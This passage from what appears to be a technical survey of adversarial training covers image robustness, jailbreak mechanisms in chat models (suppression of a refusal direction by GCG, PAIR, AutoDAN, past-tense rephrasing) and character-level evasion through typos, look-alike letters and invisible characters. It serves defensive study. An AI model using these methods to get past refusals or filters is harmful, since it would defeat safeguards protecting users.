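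The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses. Suppose that, as far as anyone can tell from the training data, new inputs of one class scatter around a pattern $\bar z$ and those of the other class around $-\bar z$. With few examples, no coordinate of $\bar z$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size. The attacker can then subtract $\bar z$ from inputs of the first class and add it to inputs of the second. Both classes now scatter around zero in the same way, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The attacker needs to know only the training data, so the same change works against every model trained on them.

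The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, and rounding the input undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust learning too. Handwritten digits are close to this case because most of their pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a rounding layer sharply reduced the number of digits needed for robust training. On CIFAR-10, the same layer made no significant difference.

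In the team's tests on CIFAR-10, a network learned to classify its training images correctly even under attack, but classified only 47% of new images correctly under the same kind of attack. Its accuracy on clean new images was about 87%, so most of the failure was specific to robustness. On a dataset of house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, accuracy on clean images levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. These results fit what a two-class Gaussian model predicts, although such a model can't prove anything about photographs.

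Training for longer does not make up for missing data, and it can make a network less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked error rates under attack throughout training. On CIFAR-10, the error on new images fell to 43.2% soon after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, the error under pixel changes of up to 4/255 rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. They call this robust overfitting. It usually does not occur in ordinary image networks, which developers commonly train for as long as they can.

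These tests used the same kind of attack as training, so an incomplete perturbation set cannot explain the rise in error. Larger networks and smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent it. The best simple remedy was to stop training early, which brought the method of Mądry and colleagues level with TRADES, a newer method with a reported error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues' lowest error figures are slightly optimistic because they picked the best point in training by test error, but that would not account for an increase of eight points or more.

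For language models, the data gap and the set gap are harder to tell apart. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model may refuse a request with an elaborate optimised string attached, yet comply when someone puts the plain request into the past tense. They blame small training sets that cover too little of natural language, and generate more varied prompts to improve coverage. One could equally describe the past tense as a change missing from $S$. Under either description, the model has trained on too little of what people may type, but the first suggests adding more requests and the second suggests adding more ways of altering each request.

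### When the search is too weak

If the search for adversarial examples during training is poor, a model can lower its training loss without becoming robust. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes two ways a network trained against a one-step attack can reach the same low loss. Either no harmful change exists near the input, or harmful changes exist but the one-step attack no longer finds them. The second case is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradient is no longer useful to an attacker even though the model is still vulnerable. The adversarial examples computed from such networks were so weak that even undefended models classified them easily.

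In an invented example, an attack can change one pixel by up to 8. The loss is 0.1 when the pixel is unchanged, 3.0 when it changes by 4, and 0.2 when it changes by 8. A one-step attack that changes the pixel by 8 at once produces a loss of only 0.2, so the image looks safe during training. An attack that moves in steps of 2 reaches the loss of 3.0 on its second step. Bai and colleagues attribute the weakness of early one-step training to this kind of sharp curvature in the loss around data points.

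Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that the failure can appear suddenly. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with one-step attacks that differed in starting point and step size, then tested them with a 50-step attack restarted ten times. Every attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step attack | Training time |
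|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Clean accuracy does not distinguish the failed networks from the others. In the failed runs, a reasonably robust network lost all resistance to multi-step attacks within a couple of passes through the data, even on its training images. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) records one such collapse at around the 13th pass. Accuracy against the multi-step attack dropped suddenly, but accuracy against the one-step training attack jumped on both training images and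 new ones, so a developer who tracked only the training attack would have mistaken the collapse for a major improvement.

Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting, in which a model continues to resist the attack on its training images but does worse on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, the model stops resisting stronger attacks on both training and new images, so more data of the same kind would not obviously help.

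Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the training attacks. A full step from the original image changes each pixel by exactly 8 or not at all, so the network is never trained on changes between those values. When they attacked the collapsed networks with a multi-step search, the damaging changes tended to fall in that range. Bai and colleagues report a rival explanation from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who found that random starts help because they make the changes slightly smaller, and that fast methods can still collapse even with random starts. *SORA* (2026) still uses plain one-step training as a baseline for testing whether other methods avoid the collapse.

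A search that uses little compute does not always leave a large search gap. On small digit networks, Wong and colleagues used formal verification to calculate exact robustness to changes of up to 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. It was 96.8% for one-step training with random starts and 96.7% for multi-step training, so the protection from one-step training was real in that case. As a simple safeguard for larger networks, they ran a five-step attack on one small batch of training images after each pass and stopped training if accuracy collapsed. On CIFAR-10, this saved the first network in the table from collapse, with 38.86% accuracy under attack but only 71.14% on clean images.

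Gradient masking is also common in defences other than adversarial retraining. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on it. Uesato and colleagues reduced the accuracy of several defences to near zero with search methods that use no gradients.

### Do different jailbreaks share one mechanism?

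If jailbreaks that look quite different all work by causing the same change inside a language model, a developer could train the model against that change directly. The model would then be less vulnerable even to attacks that nobody had thought of.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, make the case for this view. They build on work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that refusal in chat models depends heavily on one direction in the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. To find the direction, they average the activations on harmful requests and subtract the average on harmless ones:

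$$r=\operatorname{mean}\,h(\text{harmful})-\operatorname{mean}\,h(\text{harmless}).$$

Yu and colleagues call $r$ the refusal feature. They then measured how four kinds of successful attack shifted the activations: GCG, PAIR, human-written jailbreak templates, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by repeated variation and selection. In all three models tested, the average shift pointed away from refusal much more than chance would explain. When they reset the refusal feature to its usual value for harmful requests, nearly all the attacks stopped working.

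Resetting the feature gives only limited evidence that the attacks work by lowering it, because the reset restores a strong signal to refuse, which might block an attack however it worked. The measured shifts strengthen the argument by showing that the attacks do lower the feature, but they don't show that this is the only reason the attacks succeed.

ReFAT, the training method built on this idea, provides a more direct test. It removes the refusal feature from the model's activations on some harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway, so that refusal also depends on other signals. The feature shifts as the weights change, so the method recomputes it every four steps. It doesn't need to search for attacks, and its training data includes none of the four attacks. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate after ordinary refusal training on the same data, then the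 rate after ReFAT.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written templates | Removal of the refusal feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 28.3% → 13.3% | 29.1% → 11.5% | 1.5% → 0.9% | 7.2% → 5.5% | 50.8% → 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.5% → 16.6% | 43.4% → 21.8% | 50.1% → 28.5% | 15.3% → 6.5% | 70.0% → 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 54.7% → 11.6% | 29.5% → 8.8% | 11.8% → 6.5% | 9.9% → 9.9% | 44.2% → 18.8% |

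Success rates fell in almost every case, which is good evidence that the attacks have something in common. But PAIR still worked on more than a fifth of requests to Mistral-7B. The method of Xhonneux and colleagues, which trains on shifted embeddings and doesn't target the refusal feature, did about as well as ReFAT against GCG on Llama-3-8B, with an attack success rate of 11.8%. So some of ReFAT's benefit may come from disturbing the model's internal numbers during training, whether or not the disturbance targets the refusal feature. The four text attacks also ran at default settings, so the results don't show how well ReFAT would resist an adaptive attack.

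Yu and colleagues found that some GCG strings still worked on the retrained Llama model when they led it to answer in another language or in informal English. The team had calculated the refusal feature from a narrower range of instructions, and suggests using more varied ones. If the narrow range explains the failures, the training perturbations still don't cover every attack, even though they are now applied inside the model.

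*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) tested the idea that different jailbreaks share a mechanism, using 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, the researchers calculated a jailbreak vector, which is the average change in a model's activations when the jailbreak is added to a request. In four chat models that are easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different types pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

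They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, both of the same type and of others. To find out how much of the effect came from making a request seem less harmful, they repeated the test after removing the model's harmfulness direction from each vector. The attacks' average success rates, which were 100% beforehand by selection, were:

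| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same vector without the harmfulness direction | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

A vector from one type of jailbreak disabled most other types, including GCG's gibberish strings. In three of the models, removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors eliminated much of this effect. Even without that direction, the vectors still did more than random ones, and in MPT 7B removing it made almost no difference. Ball and colleagues conclude that making a request seem less harmful is a central mechanism of jailbreaks but not the only one. They acknowledge that part of the remaining effect could still come from harmfulness, because a single direction may not capture all of it.

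Two other results count against a simple version of the hypothesis. The jailbreaks that lowered the harmfulness signal most were not the most successful, and one that lowered it relatively little in Qwen1.5 worked on about 96% of requests. Subtracting the vectors also reduced scores on a general knowledge test, by up to 16 percentage points for Qwen1.5. The defence's success looked clearest in that model, so some of it may reflect wider damage to the model's abilities.

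Ball and colleagues also changed activations while the model was running, and did no retraining. A model trained against a shared direction can come to rely on other signals, which attackers can then try to suppress. The study left out encoded requests and multi-turn attacks, so its results don't show whether these use the same mechanism. If a model does not recognise a request as harmful, there would be no strong refusal signal to suppress.

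## Can a model be trained against several kinds of change at once?

On images, training a network on several kinds of change at once works much better than training on one when the attacker may choose among them. However, the resulting network is usually weaker against each kind than a network trained on that kind alone. Images are the best place to test this because researchers can define each kind of change exactly and run the same attacks on every network. Text has a similar conflict between resistance to character changes and to token changes, but the sets of changes are harder to define.

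### The kinds of change

An image is a list of numbers, and an attack on pixel values adds a change $\delta_i$ to each of them. Researchers measure the size of the whole change in three main ways:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

An $\ell_\infty$ limit, the per-pixel limit of the earlier sections, lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. An $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of the changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot. The $\ell_2$ limit falls between them, and Dai and colleagues used it to limit total change.

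The sets of changes allowed by different limits overlap only partly. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and common limits on a scale of 0 to 1 are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 12 for $\ell_1$. Moving every number by 8/255 stays within the $\ell_\infty$ limit, but the total change is about 96, eight times the $\ell_1$ limit. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 uses a twelfth of the $\ell_1$ limit but is about 32 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

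Spatial warping moves parts of the picture instead of changing their brightness. The StAdv attack shifts each pixel by its own small distance, and a simpler attack rotates or slides the whole image. None of the three measures describes such changes well.

Training against some kinds of change can also protect a model against others. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p \geq 1$*, calculate how much $\ell_2$ robustness follows from robustness in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. A linear classifier that resists all changes up to $\epsilon_1$ in $\ell_1$ and up to $\epsilon_\infty$ in $\ell_\infty$ also resists every weighted average of such changes. It therefore resists $\ell_2$ changes of up to about $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$. With the limits above, that is 0.61, which is more than the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. This result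 is for linear classifiers, but neural networks are often close to linear near a given image. Robustness to any one of $\ell_1$ changes, $\ell_\infty$ changes and warping can't be inferred from robustness to another in this way.

### Why two kinds can conflict

Suppose a classifier has to tell two classes apart using one strong feature and 100 weak ones. In the positive class the strong feature is 1 and each weak feature is 0.2. In the negative class all the signs are reversed. The classifier computes a score and answers according to its sign. Attacker A may shift every feature by up to 0.4, which is an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Attacker B may shift features by 2 in total, which is an $\ell_1$ limit. For a positive example, the score has to stay above zero:

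| Score | No attack | After attack A | After attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 1 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Average of the weak features | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.18 |

Each score resists one attacker and fails against the other, and no mixture of them resists both. A mixture with weight $a$ on the strong feature and $1-a$ on the average of the weak ones has a score of $0.2+0.8a$ without an attack. Attacker A lowers every feature by 0.4, which leaves $0.8a-0.2$. This is positive only if $a$ is above 0.25. Attacker B does the most damage by putting all its allowed change into the strong feature, which leaves $0.2-1.2a$. This is positive only if $a$ is below one sixth.

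A more elaborate classifier would do no better. Attacker A can turn a positive example into an input with a strong feature of 1 and weak features of −0.2. Attacker B can turn a negative example into the same input by moving its strong feature from −1 to 1. Whichever label the classifier gives this input, one of the attackers succeeds.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove the same result for noisy data. In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

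$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

The strong feature $x_0$ is right with probability $p_0$, which is at least one half. Each weak feature is mostly noise, but together they are informative. With $d=100$ and $\alpha=2$, the mean $\eta$ is 0.2, as in the example, and the sign of their sum gives the right class about 98% of the time. The theorem covers an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with limit $2\eta$ and an $\ell_1$ attacker with limit 2. If $R_\infty$ and $R_1$ are a classifier's error rates against them, then for every classifier

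$$\tfrac12\,(R_\infty+R_1)\;\ge\;\tfrac12 .$$

A classifier that always gives the same answer already achieves one half. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations.

For the proof, they let the $\ell_\infty$ attacker subtract $2y\eta$ from every weak feature, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The $\ell_1$ attacker flips the sign of the strong feature. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier answers $+1$ when the strong feature comes from the positive class and the weak ones from the negative class, and let $q$ be the same probability with the classes swapped. The two accuracies are then

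$$\tfrac12(1+p-q)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12(1+q-p),$$

which add up to 1. A classifier that is right 85% of the time against one attack can be right only 15% of the time against the other. These are just two of the changes the attackers could make, so the worst case may be worse still.

A second theorem concerns $\ell_\infty$ changes and small rotations or shifts. The features now form a grid, and the spatial attacker can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, where it is hard to find among the weak ones. A classifier could ignore those positions and use only the remaining weak features, but then the $\ell_\infty$ attacker defeats it. The average error is at least $\tfrac12-O(1/\sqrt N)$, so the two kinds of robustness become almost incompatible as $N$ grows. For example, shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give $N=49$.

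Both results depend on how much the attackers can change the input. If attacker B in the example could shift features by only 1 in total, a mixture with $a=0.5$ would score 0.2 after attack A and 0.1 after attack B, so it would resist both. Tramèr and Boneh also stress that their data are much simpler than real images. The theorems prove that a conflict can be unavoidable, but they don't establish whether it is unavoidable for photographs.

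### Joint training on real images

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training a model on several types of attack. In the "max" strategy, they attacked each image with every type and trained on whichever version caused the highest loss. In the "average" strategy, they trained on all the versions. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 and an $\ell_1$ limit of about 7.8. In the last column, the attacker can use either type of attack on each image.

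| Trained on | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_1$ attack | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, max | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If there were no conflict, a single network could match both specialists and reach up to 66.2% in the last column. The max strategy comes within about five points of that. It did about as well on $\ell_\infty$ changes combined with rotations and shifts, reaching 65.7% out of a possible 71.0%, while a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes alone reached 8.7%. By this measure, training on all the changes at once mostly works, with a moderate loss of accuracy.

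An attacker can also blend the two kinds of change, for instance by rotating the image half as far and adding half as much pixel noise. Tramèr and Boneh found that this lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, although the network had trained on both kinds. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Blends of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes caused a much smaller further drop, as one would expect from networks that are nearly linear close to an image.

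On the digits, separate networks reached 91.1% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$, 78.5% against $\ell_1$ and 71.8% against $\ell_2$, but the best jointly trained network reached only 52.4% when the attacker could choose among the three attacks. Part of the cause was gradient masking. A network trained with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 learns filters in its first layer that react only to pixel values above 0.3. Most pixels in these images are black, so small changes to them have no effect. An $\ell_2$ attacker can push a few pixels past 0.3, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so it doesn't show which ones to push. Under $\ell_2$ attack, this network kept 78.1% accuracy against a gradient search but only 14.0% against a search that uses no gradients. The jointly trained networks learned the same filters, so their training attacks often failed where better ones would have worked.

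Results are worse when the kinds of change differ more. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested each against four attacks, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ limit of 1. In the last column, the attacker may use any of the four.

| Trained on | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | Warping | Recolouring | Any |
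|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| $\ell_2$ | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| All, one at random | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
| All, average | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| All, max | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |

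Training on either $\ell_\infty$ changes or warping gives almost no protection against the other. The max strategy reaches 25.7% on $\ell_\infty$ and 40.0% on warping, so it loses nearly half the accuracy of a model trained only on $\ell_\infty$ and a quarter of the accuracy of one trained only on warping. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reprints these figures and uses the max row alone to represent training on all attacks. This makes the loss on $\ell_\infty$ look harder to avoid than it is, because the average strategy keeps 39.9%. But the average strategy reaches only 20.3% on warping, so the developer can choose where the loss falls but can't avoid it with either strategy.

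The max and average strategies also make training slow. They run every attack on every image, so training time grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Picking one attack at random at each step avoids the extra time, but in this test it left the network with 0.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose the attack.

### One broad set instead of several narrow ones

A defender could instead train on a single set broad enough to contain most small changes, including ones nobody has listed. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to approximate the set of all changes that a person would not notice. They passed the original and altered images through a neural network, measured the distance between the internal activations the two images produced, and trained against any change that kept this distance below a limit. In a study with online workers, the distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often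 people noticed an attack.

On CIFAR-10, the better of the method's two versions reached 27.8% accuracy when the attacker could use any of the four attacks in the table, although it was trained on none of them. Training took about a quarter as long as with the max strategy. Its accuracy under warping was 64.5%, higher than that of the network trained on warping. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the method reached 32.5% against five attacks, compared with 12.3% for the best network trained on a single kind of attack.

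Along with these gains, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 71.6%, though the other version kept 82.4% and still reached 21.9% against the four attacks. The networks were also not very robust to the broad set itself. The strongest attack Laidlaw and colleagues built within it left even the best network with 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet subset.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from modelling what people notice. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, replaced the perceptual distance with a plain $\ell_2$ penalty. Their training attack maximises

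$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)-\lambda\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much a larger change costs. There is no fixed limit, so images that the network classifies confidently get larger changes. At similar clean accuracy, this raised average accuracy on unseen attacks by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points on the ImageNet subset over the best earlier methods. They conclude that the penalty matters more than the perceptual distance.

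Lin and colleagues retrain a second network that cleans up each image before an unchanged classifier receives it. Their method adds noise, blanks out random patches and has this network repaint the picture. In the same setting as the table above, they report accuracy of 71.2% against $\ell_\infty$, 73.4% against $\ell_2$ and 56.4% against warping, with 89.1% on clean images. The first two figures are far above those of any retrained classifier in that table, and the third is slightly above that of the network trained on warping, which would suggest that the conflict is avoidable. However, the robustness tests used only 512 images, and the method's random steps make it hard for an attacker's search to find the worst change. Lin and colleagues averaged the attack over repeated random draws to account for this, but Athalye and colleagues broke many such defences, so a stronger adaptive attack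 could well lower the figures.

### What later methods have recovered

Most later work on joint training uses only the three pixel measures and reports union accuracy, the share of images that a network gets right under all the attacks. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) adds a term to the max strategy. For images that the network already gets right under one attack, the term pulls its output under a second attack towards its output under the first. *RAMP* also mixes in the parts of ordinary training updates that point in the same direction as the adversarial updates. *S2O* (2026) builds on this method with a penalty that reduces correlations between the network's weights. The table compares union accuracy for one small network, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

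| Limits ($\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$) | Max strategy | Jiang and Singh | *S2O* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 44.0% | 44.6% | not tested |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 56.4% | 59.1% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 35.6% | 37.1% | 37.5% |

Seven years of work have therefore added between two and four points on this network. Even that may overstate the benefit of the newer methods, because the max strategy reached 60.0% in the setting of the second row, slightly above the best figure there, when Jiang and Singh applied it to a network already trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes. The limits affect the results much more than the method does. The $\ell_2$ attack is the easiest of the three to resist at a limit of 0.5 in the first row, and the hardest at 1.5. This fits the calculation from Croce and Hein's result, in which resisting the other two attacks within their limits also protects against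 $\ell_2$ changes of up to about 0.61.

Larger networks trained on more data reach higher union accuracy. Jiang and Singh report 43.3% for a ResNet-50, 52.9% for a wider network pretrained on extra data, and 53.3% for a much larger one that also used extra data. Since the much larger network added only 0.4 points, the extra data probably helped more than the size. On the full ImageNet, their best network reached 29.1%, compared with 23.4% for an earlier method.

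The loss of original protection did not shrink with scale, though. Lin and colleagues list accuracies under the same $\ell_\infty$ limit for what appear to be the same two large networks before joint training. After joint training, the smaller fell from 62.70% to 55.9% and the larger from 65.87% to 54.7%. The small ResNet-18 lost less, with 47.4% after training on $\ell_\infty$ alone and 46.0% after joint training. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the large networks only had a short round of joint training at the end. Still, it doesn't support the idea that scale alone removes the conflict.

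*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several expert networks and sends each image to the ones that suit it. Its union accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 15.86% and 37.52% for the best competing methods. Using separate experts is a natural response to a conflict over features, but an attacker can also try to fool the step that picks the experts. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a combination of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither.

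Provable robustness is harder to achieve than resistance to known attacks. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) train networks so that a program can prove, for a given image, that no change within set limits will make the answer wrong. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 8/255, 0.5 and 1, training on $\ell_\infty$ gave provable robustness to all three kinds of change for 3.5% of images, and training on $\ell_2$ gave it for none. Joint training raised this to as much as 29.3%, but that network classified only 40.2% of clean images correctly.

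Many published defences still train against only one kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Their accuracy fell by 23.5 points on average when the attacker could choose the most effective of several types of limit, instead of only $\ell_\infty$. Attacks with an $\ell_1$ limit were consistently the most damaging to models trained on $\ell_\infty$.

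### Is the conflict inherent?

In Tramèr and Boneh's data, no model can withstand all the attacks, because attacks on opposite classes can produce the same input. Photographs probably don't meet that condition when the changes are too small to notice, since a single picture would have to look just like an unaltered cat and also just like an unaltered dog. This reasoning doesn't cover a rotation of 30 degrees, which is easy to notice. People classify these altered images correctly, so features that withstand all the attacks must exist, but a network may not be able to learn them from 50,000 small training images.

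The experiments suggest that limited training data causes much of the problem. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so they had enough capacity to fit the training task, but they failed on new images. This is the data gap that Schmidt and colleagues described, and joint training widened it. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) trained networks on all three pixel measures at once, using between 1,000 and 10,000 images. Robust accuracy was lower than with one measure, but error fell with more images or a stronger signal relative to the noise.

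The pattern of errors gives another clue. Jiang and colleagues split the error of a network that faces two attacks into two parts:

$$R_{\text{union}}=R_{r}+R_{\text{align}}.$$

$R_r$ is the error rate under the more damaging attack, and $R_{\text{align}}$ is the share of images that resist that attack but fail under the other one. For Tramèr and Boneh's best network against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$, $R_r$ is 37.5% and $R_{\text{align}}$ is 1.4%. Nearly all the images that fail under the $\ell_\infty$ attack also fail under the $\ell_1$ attack, so increasing the overlap between the images protected against each attack could reduce the total error by at most 1.4 points. Most of the error comes from images that are hard to protect against even one attack, and training on both attacks causes part of that error.

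Conflicts also differ from pair to pair, and training on one attack often weakens resistance to another without the reverse being true. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) took a CIFAR-10 network that already resisted $\ell_\infty$ changes and measured how training on each of 21 attacks affected resistance to the others. Training on pixel-value attacks helped against most "semantic" attacks, which alter an image in ways that pixel measures don't capture, but training on most semantic attacks made the network weaker against pixel-value attacks. The effects summed to −0.355, so gains and losses nearly cancelled out, with a slight net loss.

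Jiang and colleagues found the same asymmetry in guaranteed robustness. On CIFAR-10, training on both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ instead of $\ell_\infty$ alone raised the average share of images with proven resistance to several geometric changes from 28.1% to as much as 34.9%. A network trained for geometric changes had little resistance to pixel-value changes. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to start with pixel-value attacks and then add the others, checking after each addition that the earlier protection remains.

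## Why do changes to single characters get past retrained language models?

A misspelling that a reader barely notices can give a language model a very different input, because the model processes tokens rather than letters. Retraining on other attacks, such as swapped words, rarely includes these inputs, so the model stays about as easy to fool with typos. Retraining on character changes does help, but there are far too many possible changes to list, and a model that withstands one edit may still be fooled by several.

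### How a typo changes the tokens

A tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with a number, which the model uses to look up an embedding. Most tokenisers build their vocabulary from a large collection of text, giving common words a single token and breaking rarer ones into several.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "doctor" to compare tokenisers. The tokeniser of mBERT, a multilingual version of the language model BERT, keeps "doctor" as a single token but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "##tro", where ## marks a piece that continues a word. Neither piece is the token for "doctor", and the ID numbers that represent them contain no information about spelling, so the model can connect them to "doctor" only if it learned to do so from its training text. That may well happen with common typos, and a tokeniser built from web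 pages may have its own token for "teh". But any particular rare misspelling hardly ever occurs in training.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared replacing characters at random with dropping whole words. At the same rate of corruption, replacing characters changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much. Part of that difference arises because one rate applies to characters and the other to words. If each character has a 10% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing an error, whereas dropping 10% of words leaves the other 90% intact. The tokeniser clearly matters too. Models with different tokenisers declined at almost the same pace when words were missing, but at quite different paces when characters were wrong. Models that shared a tokeniser differed much less.

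In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what the odd tokens do inside four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding filler words such as "um" made prompts longer but barely affected accuracy, so length is not the problem. Among 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly, the odds of a wrong answer were nearly twice as high when typos broke up words one standard deviation more.

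The fragments also drew a large share of the model's attention, the weighting that sets how much each token contributes to the processing of the others. Making the model ignore odd tokens lowered accuracy further, by up to 31 points on school mathematics problems, because the fragments are all that is left of the original word. When Zhu and colleagues imposed the attention pattern from the clean text on the misspelled text, three of the four models did worse. Restoring both the attention pattern and the original embeddings recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models.

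### The kinds of change

Edit distance counts most of these changes as very small:

| Change | Example | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | first → firsdt | 1 |
| Deletion | discovered → discovred | 1 |
| Replacement | Minister → Monister | 1 |
| Swap of neighbouring letters | language → lnaguage | 2 |
| Added space | language → lang uage | 1 |
| Look-alike letter | Latin "a" → Cyrillic "a" | 1 |
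| Invisible character | a character of no width inside a word | 1 |

The first four examples come from Moradi and Samwald (2021), *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*. Random errors of these four kinds lowered BERT's score at sorting questions by topic from 90.4 to about 76 or 77. A swap counts as two edits because it changes the letters at two positions, so a model trained against every one-character edit has not been trained on swaps.

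Adding or deleting a space has an outsized effect because many tokenisers cut text at spaces before they apply their vocabulary. An added space splits a word into two fragments that the tokeniser can't rejoin, and a deleted space joins two words into one string that may not be in the vocabulary.

Look-alike letters and invisible characters are harder for people to spot than typos. The Latin and Cyrillic "a" look the same, but computers store them under different codes, so a word containing the wrong one no longer matches its usual token. Training a text-message classifier on inserted characters largely failed to protect it against look-alikes, possibly because an inserted letter usually leaves familiar Latin pieces around it, whereas a look-alike from another alphabet introduces tokens that English training text rarely contains.

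Developers can filter out some of these changes before the tokeniser runs. For example, standard Unicode normalisation turns circled letters into plain ones. It does not change the Cyrillic "a", because that is an ordinary letter in Russian and replacing it everywhere would damage Russian text. Deleting every invisible character would cause errors in Persian, which uses one in normal spelling. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that were identical except for their tokenisers, and all of them handled unusual Unicode formatting poorly.

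### Too many to list, but not to search

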